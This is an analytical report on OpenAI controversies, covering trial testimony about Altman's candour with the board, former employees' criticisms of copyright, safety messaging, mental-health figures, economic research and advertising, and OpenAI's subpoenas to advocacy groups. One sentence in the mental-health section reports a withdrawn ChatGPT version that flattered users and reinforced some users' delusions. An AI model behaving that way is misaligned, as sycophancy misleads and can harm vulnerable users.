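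A document from September 2022 shows that her complaints predate the firing and the lawsuit. She objected in it to constant changes of priority and asked Altman to raise concerns with her directly rather than through others. She apparently shared it with him at the time. But most of this describes bad management, and she testified that her concerns were "completely management related".

Murati was also a useful witness for OpenAI. She said the company had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. She had wanted Altman back, but she could have believed that he had misled her and still thought that firing him this way would wreck the company. She testified that the problems continued after his return.

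Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had added significantly to the board's own, but that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her staff this after the firing. If Murati had explained publicly what she had told the directors, employees would have had a better basis for deciding whom to support.

### Altman's answers

When Altman testified on 12 May, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had said under oath that Altman lied to or misled people. Altman said he wasn't aware of what they had said but did not agree, Piedmont Exedra reported. When Molo asked if he had misled people in business, Altman answered, "I do not think so," according to DW. He attributed his firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, which closely matches WilmerHale's published conclusion.

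Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and felt bad about "the misunderstandings", according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. Here he denied intending to deceive the board but did not dispute most of the underlying events. As with his denial about OpenAI's exit terms, the events are much easier to check than his state of mind.

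### Toner's examples under oath

The sworn evidence supports Toner's account of ChatGPT's launch. She testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter, and McCauley agreed that Altman's failure to inform the board was one of the incidents behind the firing. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, said the "entire board" had expressed extreme concern about it. Zilis has children with Musk and his lawyers represented her, so she was hardly neutral, but her account matches those of two directors with no such connection to him. Toner also said she wasn't surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed". That suggests a habit of leaving directors out rather than a special effort to hide ChatGPT.

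Toner's account that Altman did not disclose his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund is also well supported. She testified that D'Angelo heard questions about the fund's structure at a dinner and emailed the board and Altman about it. Directors learned that Altman owned the fund only in the exchange that followed. Altman answered that he had been its general partner, the person who controls a fund, only temporarily. He said that giving the role to an executive with OpenAI equity would have had bad tax consequences, and that he never received any money from the fund, according to Lopatto and Field, in another part of the same running coverage.

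Altman's explanation is a good answer to any suggestion that he was enriching himself, but it doesn't explain why directors had to find out by asking. It is less clear whether the fund gave him a financial interest, since Toner said he had a stake in it and Altman said he took nothing from it. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that he confirmed a separate, indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator. Molo pointed out that Altman had not mentioned this interest when he told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI.

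Toner's third claim, about safety processes, is partly supported. In her deposition, McCauley identified three incidents involving the deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviewed models before release.

Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided that GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of OpenAI's main model, did not need to go to the safety board. Peters's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* reports that she found this did not match Kwon's account and sent the model for review anyway. Kwon was the best person to say what the lawyers had advised. Murati's testimony supports the charge that Altman misinformed a colleague about a safety process, but Toner had accused him of misinforming the board.

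Murati's account also undermines part of Musk's case. Molo asked David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk's side, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Schizer said no board could accept such conduct, Piedmont Exedra reported. But if Murati was right, the model did go through a safety review.

Another incident involved a test of GPT-4 in India. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified that Microsoft had released a version of the model there through its Bing search engine before the safety board had evaluated it. She didn't think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents for more powerful ones. McCauley agreed that Altman had failed to tell directors about the missing review. As a director, she would have known what the board was told, but she was less well placed to know when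 Altman found out.

The remaining incident is closest to what Toner alleged. Asked whether Altman's assurance that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 was another factor in the firing, McCauley answered, "Yes, that was a factor." Her answer confirms that the assurance influenced the directors, but it does not establish which approvals were missing or whether Altman knew they were missing.

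These incidents seem to conflict with WilmerHale's finding that the firing did not arise from concerns about product safety. The two could be consistent if the directors were less worried about the models than about whether they could rely on Altman's account of them. McCauley described "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

**The attempt to remove Toner.** In October 2023, Toner published a paper that included some criticism of OpenAI and praised Anthropic. McCauley agreed under oath that Altman had misrepresented her as saying that Toner should obviously leave the board. McCauley is the best witness to whether she said this, but the director who heard it from Altman would be a better witness to his exact words. Altman's general denial covers this episode, though neither Piedmont Exedra nor Lopatto and Field recorded a specific answer from him. The evidence supports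 Toner's claim that Altman misquoted a colleague, but it does not establish why he did so.

Altman wanted her gone, and Sutskever said he had also supported removing her at one point. Sutskever said he had found it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such an article. Altman could have made an honest case for her departure.

### Other complaints about the board

Toner's deposition also included examples in which she could not prove dishonesty. In April 2023 Altman told the board that D'Angelo should leave because he had a conflict of interest, as Quora had a product that used AI models from several companies. The directors had already agreed that only close involvement with a company training its own competing models would disqualify a director, and Quora was not training any. When Toner objected, Brockman gave a different reason. She concluded that the two men were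 looking for an excuse to remove a director who had begun to supervise them more closely. The emails could confirm the sequence of events, but the motive is her inference.

She also testified that Altman had contributed to a deadlock over adding an AI safety expert to the board, and that he generally proposed people with more commercial backgrounds. That may have been an honest disagreement about what the board needed. Altman also suggested donating several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a politician he expected to rejoin the board. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected, and he dropped the idea. The donation would have put Hurd's independence as a director at risk, but Altman had been open about the proposal.

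Campbell gave mixed evidence about OpenAI's wider safety record. She said the company had become more focused on products while she worked there, and that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, she conceded that building AGI probably required a lot of money and that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI had a better approach to safety than xAI. The comparison was awkward for Musk but irrelevant to whether Altman had been candid.

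### How the board handled the firing

OpenAI had good reason to criticise how the directors reached their decision. Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced" in such matters. His memo recommended speaking to several employees, but he did not recall discussing this with other directors. Altman testified that the board told him only that he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain further. He therefore had no chance to correct any mistakes in Sutskever's memo, which relied heavily on one colleague.

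The directors acted in secret because Sutskever feared that Altman would stop them if he found out, but this left them unable to answer employees who wanted to know what Altman had done. These failings make the memo weaker evidence and may have lost the directors the support they needed. The failings do not undermine claims that directors could confirm from their own experience, such as how they learned about ChatGPT.

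Eddy also asked Sutskever about Toner's connections to Anthropic. Sutskever testified that, during the weekend after the firing, the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He recalled Toner as the director most supportive of the merger and said the talks ended very quickly. He also recalled her telling executives that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. This testimony is a reason to be cautious about Toner's judgements of Altman's motives, but it gives little reason to doubt her account of the ChatGPT launch, which Zilis corroborated despite having very different loyalties.

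### The verdict

On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) makes clear that the "substantial amount of evidence" she cited for the jury's finding concerned when the legal time limit had run out.

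The verdict ended the case before jurors could consider its merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. The jurors therefore never decided whether Altman or his critics had told the truth about the board. Even if Musk had sued in time, the jury would have decided whether OpenAI's founders had misused his donations and broken promises to him. Altman's dealings with Toner and McCauley were relevant mainly to his credibility as a witness.

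Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. A successful appeal could bring the same witnesses back to court, but a new jury would still rule on Musk's donations, not on whether the board was right to fire Altman.

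## OpenAI's replies on copyright, mental health, economic research and advertising

Between 2024 and 2026, five former OpenAI employees made criticisms that outsiders can check more easily than the claim that Altman misled his directors, which depends largely on private conversations. Their criticisms concern copyright law, old announcements, user statistics, published research and advertising rules. OpenAI's replies to some of these critics contained more to examine than its replies to Leike and Robinson, which were mostly reassurance.

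### Suchir Balaji on fair use

The researcher Suchir Balaji left OpenAI in August 2024 after nearly four years. That October he said the company had broken copyright law by training its models on other people's work without permission. US law allows some unauthorised copying as "fair use". Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work copied, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. In *When does generative AI qualify for fair use?*, Balaji (2024) applied these four factors to ChatGPT and concluded that none seemed to favour OpenAI.

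Balaji mainly argued that ChatGPT competes with its own sources. A programmer who asks it why a sum comes out slightly wrong no longer needs to visit Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. He cited a study that found traffic there fell by about 12% after ChatGPT's release, but found no similar decline on Reddit. He also pointed out that OpenAI had paid some publishers for licences, and argued that copying without a licence therefore deprives other owners of income.

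Balaji then tried to estimate how much of the information in ChatGPT's answers comes from its training data, even when ChatGPT copies no sentence outright. He used entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and assumed that ordinary English has about 0.95 bits per character. If an answer has only 0.19 bits per character, his method attributes the missing 80% to the training data. A few sample answers gave results between 73% and 94%. He called the analysis rough and said the estimates could be too high. An answer may also be predictable because it states a well-known fact, which copyright doesn't protect, but he didn't discuss this problem.

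OpenAI replied, in a statement quoted by Meyer, that it used "publicly available data, in a manner protected by fair use and related principles", and that "long-standing and widely accepted legal precedents" supported this. It named no precedent and did not address Balaji's evidence about markets, though a company defending several copyright lawsuits has good reason not to argue them in the press. That the data was "publicly available" doesn't settle much, since articles on a newspaper's website are still under copyright even if anyone can read them.

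Court rulings have since partly supported both sides. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies sued by book authors, in decisions that the law professor Edward Lee (2025) discussed in Senate subcommittee testimony. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training was fair use and called the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". Copyhype (2025), a copyright blog, argues that he mistook impressive technology for a legally transformative use, which has to relate back to the original work. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had failed to produce good evidence of market harm, but said that such copying would often be illegal.

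Both judges rejected the argument about lost licence fees as circular, because an owner can claim a fee only if the use needs permission. They disagreed about Balaji's argument on substitutes. Chhabria thought AI models could harm authors by flooding the market with competing works, while Alsup compared that complaint to objecting when schools teach children to write.

Another AI company, Ross Intelligence, lost in court in February 2025. A trial judge ruled that it had infringed copyright by copying editorial material from Westlaw, a legal database, to build a research tool, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Fair Use and Generative AI*. A federal appeals court agreed in September 2026 that the copying was not fair use, but it distinguished Ross's tool from generative AI, The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Anthropic also paid $1.5 billion to settle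 separate claims over pirated books, so how a company obtained its data matters as well as how it used the data.

The combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). OpenAI's claim that its own training is fair use is therefore untested, as is Balaji's claim that it isn't. Judges disagree about how to apply the older precedents to AI, even if the precedents themselves are widely accepted.

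### Miles Brundage on GPT-2

In March 2025 a former employee rebutted OpenAI's published account of its approach to safety. The account used GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, as an example of an older way of thinking. OpenAI argued that if very powerful AI were going to arrive in a sudden jump, it would make sense to treat today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and said it had treated GPT-2 that way. It now expected gradual progress, so it preferred to learn from each system as people used it.

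Miles Brundage, who had resigned as head of OpenAI's AGI readiness team five months earlier, accused the company of rewriting history. He said it had released GPT-2 gradually and shared what it learned at each stage, much as it releases models now. Ijaz reports in *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company* that Brundage worried OpenAI's new account would make safety concerns look like overreactions. The article includes no reply from OpenAI.

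The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (February 2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full GPT-2 model because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It released a much smaller version as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", admitted that it wasn't sure this was the right decision, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI did learn from each release of GPT-2, although its 2025 account contrasts GPT-2 with that approach.

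OpenAI's description is fairer in hindsight, since GPT-2 is weak by later standards and did little harm. But nobody could be sure of that in February 2019, and a precaution isn't a mistake just because the feared harm doesn't happen. Brundage's version also slightly overstates how much OpenAI planned in advance. The February announcement did not set out the later stages, so OpenAI seems to have worked out some of the gradual release as it went along.

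### Steven Adler on mental health

On 14 October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon produce erotica for verified adults, and presented the decision as treating "adult users like adults" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). He said OpenAI had "mitigated" the serious mental health problems some users had experienced.

Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021 and left in late 2024, asked for proof in a *New York Times* essay, reprinted in DT Next as *Moral hazard*. He wrote that Altman had offered little evidence, and he called for regular public reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter. He had reason to doubt, because that spring OpenAI had withdrawn a version of ChatGPT that reinforced some users' delusions, and later admitted that it hadn't tested the model for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

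OpenAI published its first detailed figures on 27 October, which Raicu notes was the day before Adler's essay appeared. OpenAI was therefore responding to the wider criticism, not to the essay, although Adler was able to comment on the figures.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains the method. Staff wrote detailed guides to warning signs and to good and bad answers, and had outside clinicians review them. They then estimated what percentage of users showed those signs in a given week and how often ChatGPT's answers fell short. The Decoder converted the percentages into numbers of people, using OpenAI's figure of about 800 million weekly users.

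| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Fall in poor answers in real use since August 2025 | Fall in poor answers compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% | 39% |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | About 80% | 42% |

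The counts are rough. They cover people whose messages showed possible signs, which don't amount to a diagnosis, and some people are counted in more than one row. OpenAI compared the task to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its system wrongly flagged 7 in every 10,000 users who had no symptoms, those errors would account for the whole 0.07%. The system also misses some people, so the true figure could be higher. The counts don't measure whether ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's distress.

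Adler complained that OpenAI had left out the historical comparisons that would show whether things had improved. His complaint was correct for the share of people affected, because OpenAI gave no earlier figure to compare with its 0.07%, so readers couldn't tell whether the problem was growing or shrinking. OpenAI also warned that future figures might not be directly comparable because its methods would change.

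OpenAI did compare the quality of ChatGPT's answers between versions, and the results partly support Altman. The estimates for real use compare a new version of GPT-5 with the one released on 15 August, so they cover only about ten weeks. They are also relative, and OpenAI didn't give a starting rate, so a 65% fall could mean that poor answers dropped from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%.

The company also ran an automated test using difficult conversations about psychosis and similar problems, and the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92%. Clinicians found smaller improvements, though they were comparing the new model with the older GPT-4o. They reviewed more than 1,800 answers and agreed with one another about what a good answer was only 71–77% of the time.

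OpenAI's evidence supports Altman's claim if he meant that ChatGPT was answering distressed people better, but the claim is untested if he meant that fewer people were coming to harm. There appears to be no second public set of figures on how many users show these signs. By October 2026 ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, so an unchanged rate of 0.15% would now mean about 1.8 million people a week.

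In May 2026 OpenAI described a way of helping ChatGPT recognise danger that becomes clear only over several messages or conversations, but its results came from internal testing. OpenAI also reported that California has combined a number of lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding. Discovery in those cases could provide better evidence by revealing how often the company's own systems flagged users and what happened next.

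### Tom Cunningham on economic research

Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's research team, left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, which WIRED reported that December, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek's summary of the story, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), reported that at least one other member of the team had left. It also cited anonymous sources who said OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on economic harms such as job losses.

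OpenAI denied suppressing research. Rob Friedlander, a spokesperson, said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji as its first chief economist in 2024, and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits. This answers the allegation only in part, because a team can grow and still avoid unwelcome subjects.

An internal message from Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, is more informative because he wrote it for staff, not the press. He said he wasn't against discussing "hard subjects". However, he said people expected OpenAI to "take agency for the outcomes" because it was "not just a research institution" but also the leading company putting AI into the world. Kwon thus accepted that the company's commercial role affected how it should handle research, which is close to what Cunningham had complained about. He didn't admit that OpenAI had buried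 anything, and he may have meant only that it should propose remedies along with bad news.

Brundage had made a related complaint when he resigned in October 2024. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he wanted "more freedom to publish", although he still thought the company was an exciting place for many kinds of work. OpenAI's economic researchers had reported to Brundage until Chatterji took over their team that month, according to Meyer, so the two complaints may partly be about the same problem.

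OpenAI's later publications partly support its denial. In April 2026, *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) sorted 921 occupations, covering about 148 million American jobs, by whether AI can do much of the work, whether a person is still necessary, and whether lower prices would create enough new demand to keep people employed.

- 18% of jobs, or about 27 million, were at higher risk of automation in the short term.
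- 24%, or about 35 million, might see employment fall as the work changed.
- 12% could grow because of AI.
- 46% would probably see less change in the short term.

A company trying to hide economic harms would be unlikely to publish the first two figures. But the presentation was more reassuring than the numbers. Richmond stressed that the categories were "not job-loss forecasts", and Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) repeated the hopeful message. Axios also reported that unemployment had risen less among workers in the jobs most at risk than among those in the group facing the least immediate change, which supports that message.

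Outsiders can examine only some of this work. Richmond explained that the judgments about which jobs need a person and how demand would respond to lower prices came from GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's own models. Other researchers could put the same questions to another model, but they can't check OpenAI's data on how people use ChatGPT at work.

Independent economists have also found limited effects, so the mild tone isn't proof of spin. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), describes the effects on the labour market so far as "small and somewhat mixed". But SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports some evidence that AI is reducing demand for young white-collar workers. Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, and AI may explain part of the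 rise.

OpenAI continued to publish, releasing a European version of the jobs study in June 2026, research on how workers take on tasks outside their usual roles in September, and a study of freelance work with the hiring platform Upwork in November. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* introduces the Upwork study as showing "shifting demand" for freelancers and larger budgets for AI-related projects. Friedlander's claim of expansion has therefore held up, at least in the amount of work published.

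The complaint was about what OpenAI decided not to publish, which these publications can't show. A list of the projects that managers had delayed or dropped would help to settle it, as would a rule that the team announces each study in advance and publishes whatever it finds. Without either, the denial of suppression is untested, although the April report makes a blanket ban on bad news unlikely.

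Cunningham now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. His last listed paper from OpenAI, on how people use ChatGPT, included Chatterji and Zoë Hitzig as co-authors. Hitzig left the company five months after Cunningham did.

### Zoë Hitzig on advertising

Hitzig resigned in February 2026, as OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She had spent two years there working on AI models and safety guidelines. She worried about what OpenAI might do with conversations in which people had discussed their health, relationships and beliefs, but did not object to advertising itself, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. She wrote that users had created "an archive of human candor that has no precedent", partly because they thought ChatGPT had no ulterior motive.

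According to The Decoder, she compared OpenAI to Facebook, which promised strong privacy protections early on and then weakened them under pressure from its advertising business. She was predicting how OpenAI's rules would change over time, so the company could keep every promise in the first months without proving her wrong.

OpenAI's advertising rules are specific enough to follow. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) records the main ones as of May. Pogorelec's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) adds the limit on personal data, and gen-ai.news' *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the position as of October.

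| Stated limit | Latest known position | How an outsider could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ads carry a label and appear apart from ChatGPT's answer | Still the rule in October 2026, including for a new format with pictures | Look at the screen |
| Ads do not influence answers | Still the rule in October 2026 | Compare answers from many accounts with and without ads |
| Plus and Pro subscribers see no ads | Still the rule in October 2026 | Use a paid account |
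| The current conversation determines the ad, not past chats or memories | The rule in August 2026 | Very hard without OpenAI's records |

No breach of these four limits has been reported, but OpenAI has loosened a rule on subject matter. When it announced the test in January 2026, it said ads would not appear near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that by August OpenAI was accepting some health and finance ads and had changed its advertising rules four times since March. This may not break the original promise, because OpenAI can accept an ad for a health product without showing it to someone who is describing their symptoms, but it is a step in the direction Hitzig predicted.

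OpenAI has supported its most important promise, the one about answers, with a technical explanation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the system for choosing ads runs separately from the one that writes replies. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries, looks for matching ads, and uses a language model to interpret the chat and suggest candidates. By this account, an advertiser can't pay to change a particular answer. But OpenAI would still have an incentive to train ChatGPT to keep people talking, because longer conversations create more chances to show ads. The explanation also confirms that software reads what users confide to ChatGPT and uses it to choose which ads they see.

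The separation between ads and answers may become harder to see. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, wrote in January that people might soon see an ad and "directly ask the questions you need to make a purchase decision". *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects that this could lead to ads inside the chatbot's answers. A label could still show users when they were talking to an advertiser, but they would have to notice it mid-conversation.

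The commercial pressure Hitzig described is growing. OpenAI's advertising business had annualized revenue of $1 billion by the end of August 2026, and in October it reached 89 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers. Outside researchers Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) conducted a large-scale analysis of who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*. Similar studies every few months could show whether the rules are weakening, as they did at Facebook over a period of years.

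## OpenAI's subpoenas to advocacy groups

In August 2025 OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed documents from nonprofit groups that had criticised its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company. Some of these groups had worked with former OpenAI employees, and at least one held records of confidential conversations with them. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Elon Musk, who was suing the company, was secretly funding its critics. Several of the groups accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate them.

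### How a subpoena to an outsider works

A lawyer in a US federal lawsuit can issue a subpoena to a person or group outside the case without a judge's approval, so receiving one doesn't mean a court considers the demand reasonable. Someone must then deliver the subpoena, usually by hand.

The legal test of relevance is loose. A document only has to bear on a claim or defence in the case, even if it proves nothing by itself. But a subpoena must also be proportionate to the needs of the case, and lawyers have a duty not to impose undue trouble or expense on those who aren't parties to it.

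A recipient who thinks a subpoena is too broad can object in writing, normally within 14 days. The recipient can then withhold the disputed documents unless a judge orders their release, which the requesting side must seek by filing a motion to compel. Lawyers often negotiate a narrower request first. A recipient can also ask a judge to cancel the subpoena, which costs more. Ignoring it completely risks a penalty for contempt of court.

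OpenAI's subpoena to Meta in the Musk case went through most of these stages. According to Quartz, OpenAI served it on 18 June 2025 and Meta objected on 2 July. After the two sides had discussed the objections four times, OpenAI asked the court to order Meta to comply.

### Who received them

OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits arose from its claims against Musk. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI in February 2025, and that its board unanimously rejected the offer, which the company called a "sham bid". OpenAI claimed that he had harassed it for years through lawsuits, public statements and the bid. On 12 August a judge refused to dismiss the harassment claim, according to Reuters' *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025). If Musk had secretly paid nonprofits to attack OpenAI, evidence of the payments could have supported that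 claim.

A week later, a man with legal papers knocked on the door of Tyler Johnston in Oklahoma, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. Johnston was away, so he received OpenAI's two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for him and one for his organisation. Field (2025) reports in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that The Midas Project had published a 50-page report, *The OpenAI Files*, and organised an open letter about the restructuring with more than 10,000 signatures.

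That same month, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin with a subpoena at home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Calvin is the general counsel of Encode, a policy group with three full-time staff, which also received a subpoena. Encode was then working on SB 53, a California AI safety bill that the legislature was still debating. It had also filed an amicus brief (an outsider's opinion submitted to the court) in Musk's case and had supported some of his arguments.

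Field names five other recipients: the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). That makes seven, consistent with the "at least seven" that Futurism attributes to NBC News. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, received a personal subpoena in August, and the institute received its own on 2 October.

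### What OpenAI asked for

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, posted on X the nine requests OpenAI had made to Encode. The blogger thezvi reprinted them in full in *OpenAI #15*.

| Request | Subject | Limited to Musk and his possible partners? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Musk's part in founding Encode | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | Coordination or communication with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or FLI about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes, if FLI counts as a partner |
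| 4 | Donations, loans or investments from Musk | Yes |
| 5 | The name of everyone who had funded Encode, with amounts and dates | No |
| 6 | OpenAI's governance and structure, and any changes to them | No |
| 7 | SB 53 | No |
| 8 | Musk's involvement in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| 9 | Any bid to buy OpenAI or its assets | Limited to bids, but by anyone |

Most of the requests were about Musk, as Kwon said, but three were not limited to him and covered far more material. In request 7, OpenAI asked for everything "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", "including" anything about Musk's involvement. Because Musk's involvement was only one example of what OpenAI wanted, the request, read literally, covered every email Encode had ever sent about the bill.

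None of the nine requests mentions former employees, journalists or legislators, but the broad ones would have covered communications with them. Request 7 covered Encode's messages to state senators about SB 53, and request 6 covered anything a former employee had told Encode about how OpenAI was run. Calvin was therefore right about the requests' effect when he wrote that OpenAI had asked for his private texts and emails with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

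In its subpoena to Johnston, OpenAI requested all of his group's funding sources and all documents about OpenAI's governance or potential investments in the company. The subpoena did not mention SB 53. Johnston said in October 2025 that the request was "practically speaking" for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. In a later interview quoted by Futurism, he said OpenAI was "asking for every former employee we had spoken to and what we said". His earlier wording was more careful because it described what the request would have produced.

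Other groups received similarly broad demands. OpenAI reportedly asked LASST for its documents on SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, and on AB 501, a bill that might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told Field that OpenAI had asked a few specific questions about Musk and Meta, then requested all the foundation's information on OpenAI's structure. She called it "clearly a fishing expedition".

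Former employees had particular reason to worry about these demands. Field reports that *The OpenAI Files* drew on confidential conversations with former staff. OpenAI had released most former employees from their non-disparagement clauses in 2024, but they still had to keep its internal information secret. OpenAI could have learned from The Midas Project's records who had talked and whether anyone had broken that obligation. Courts can limit who sees documents produced in discovery, sometimes to outside lawyers alone, but confidential sources would still have had to trust those limits.

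### Kwon's defence

Calvin published his full account on 10 October, after the governor had signed SB 53, and Kwon replied the same day. Kwon said Encode had been one of the first outside groups to file in support of Musk, and that its funding "has not been fully disclosed". He said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company. He wrote that subpoenas were "a routine step in litigation" and carried no penalty, and that if Encode had no relevant information it could say so.

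The subpoenas reflected a real concern that a competitor might be funding a campaign against OpenAI. Musk owned a competing AI company, had sued OpenAI repeatedly and had tried to buy it. American charities generally don't have to disclose their donors to the public, so a company that suspects a competitor of funding such a campaign has few other ways to find out. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, had made the same argument in September, saying the groups would "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" when asked who funded them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

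Kwon was right that Encode had filed a brief, but this explains only some of OpenAI's subpoenas. Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, pointed out that filing an amicus brief doesn't make an organisation a party to the case. Delaware's attorney general had filed one too. According to Page, companies very rarely subpoena nonprofits for filing amicus briefs, and LASST, The Midas Project and Ekō had not filed any. Page was not neutral, because he had worked with several of the groups on a letter against the restructuring, but anyone can check the court record to see who filed.

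Kwon then gave a different reason for the other subpoenas. He said several organisations had "joined in" after Musk sued and had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring, which raised questions about their funding and coordination. This is a much weaker ground for suspicion, because people can oppose the same plan for their own reasons. Twelve former OpenAI employees had also tried to file a brief in the case, and the AI researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to Kwon that most of the AI safety community was sceptical of the restructuring.

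Page said Encode's brief already included the relevant funding information. He and Kwon could both be right, since a statement about who paid for a brief does not have to list everyone who supports the organisation.

Kwon said that asking for "all" documents was standard language, which lawyers on each side then narrow through objections and negotiation. Lawyers do often start by asking for more than they expect to get, but a company that can afford a long negotiation has an advantage over a three-person charity. OpenAI does not seem to have offered Encode a narrower request, and Calvin said the company never replied to Encode's formal objection. Kwon said only that the two sides' lawyers had dealt with each other civilly, and that Encode's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused to answer other requests.

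Kwon said that OpenAI's law firm had used its usual company to deliver the subpoenas, that deputies often do this work part-time, and that someone had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Calvin described the visit to his home as a surprise. Nobody has published a record of the call, but the rest of Kwon's explanation is plausible, and OpenAI wasn't alone in pursuing people at home. On the day Calvin posted, *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'* (Eslinger, 2025) reported that Musk's side had tried 11 times to hand a subpoena to OpenAI's former interim chief executive. A judge eventually let them send it by Federal Express. But she was a central witness to the events in dispute, in which Johnston had no role.

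Subpoenas to outsiders are routine, but most of the experienced observers who commented on OpenAI's found their breadth unusual. The journalist Timothy Lee said he had covered cases like this for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving this way. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that such demands might be appropriate in a fight between two giant companies but were "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought Lee's phrase "scorched-earth" was "extremely hyperbolic".

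Lee also suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, which would explain the wording without any plan to frighten critics. But Kwon defended the requests and didn't offer this explanation, so by October at least one senior executive had seen the requests and supported them.

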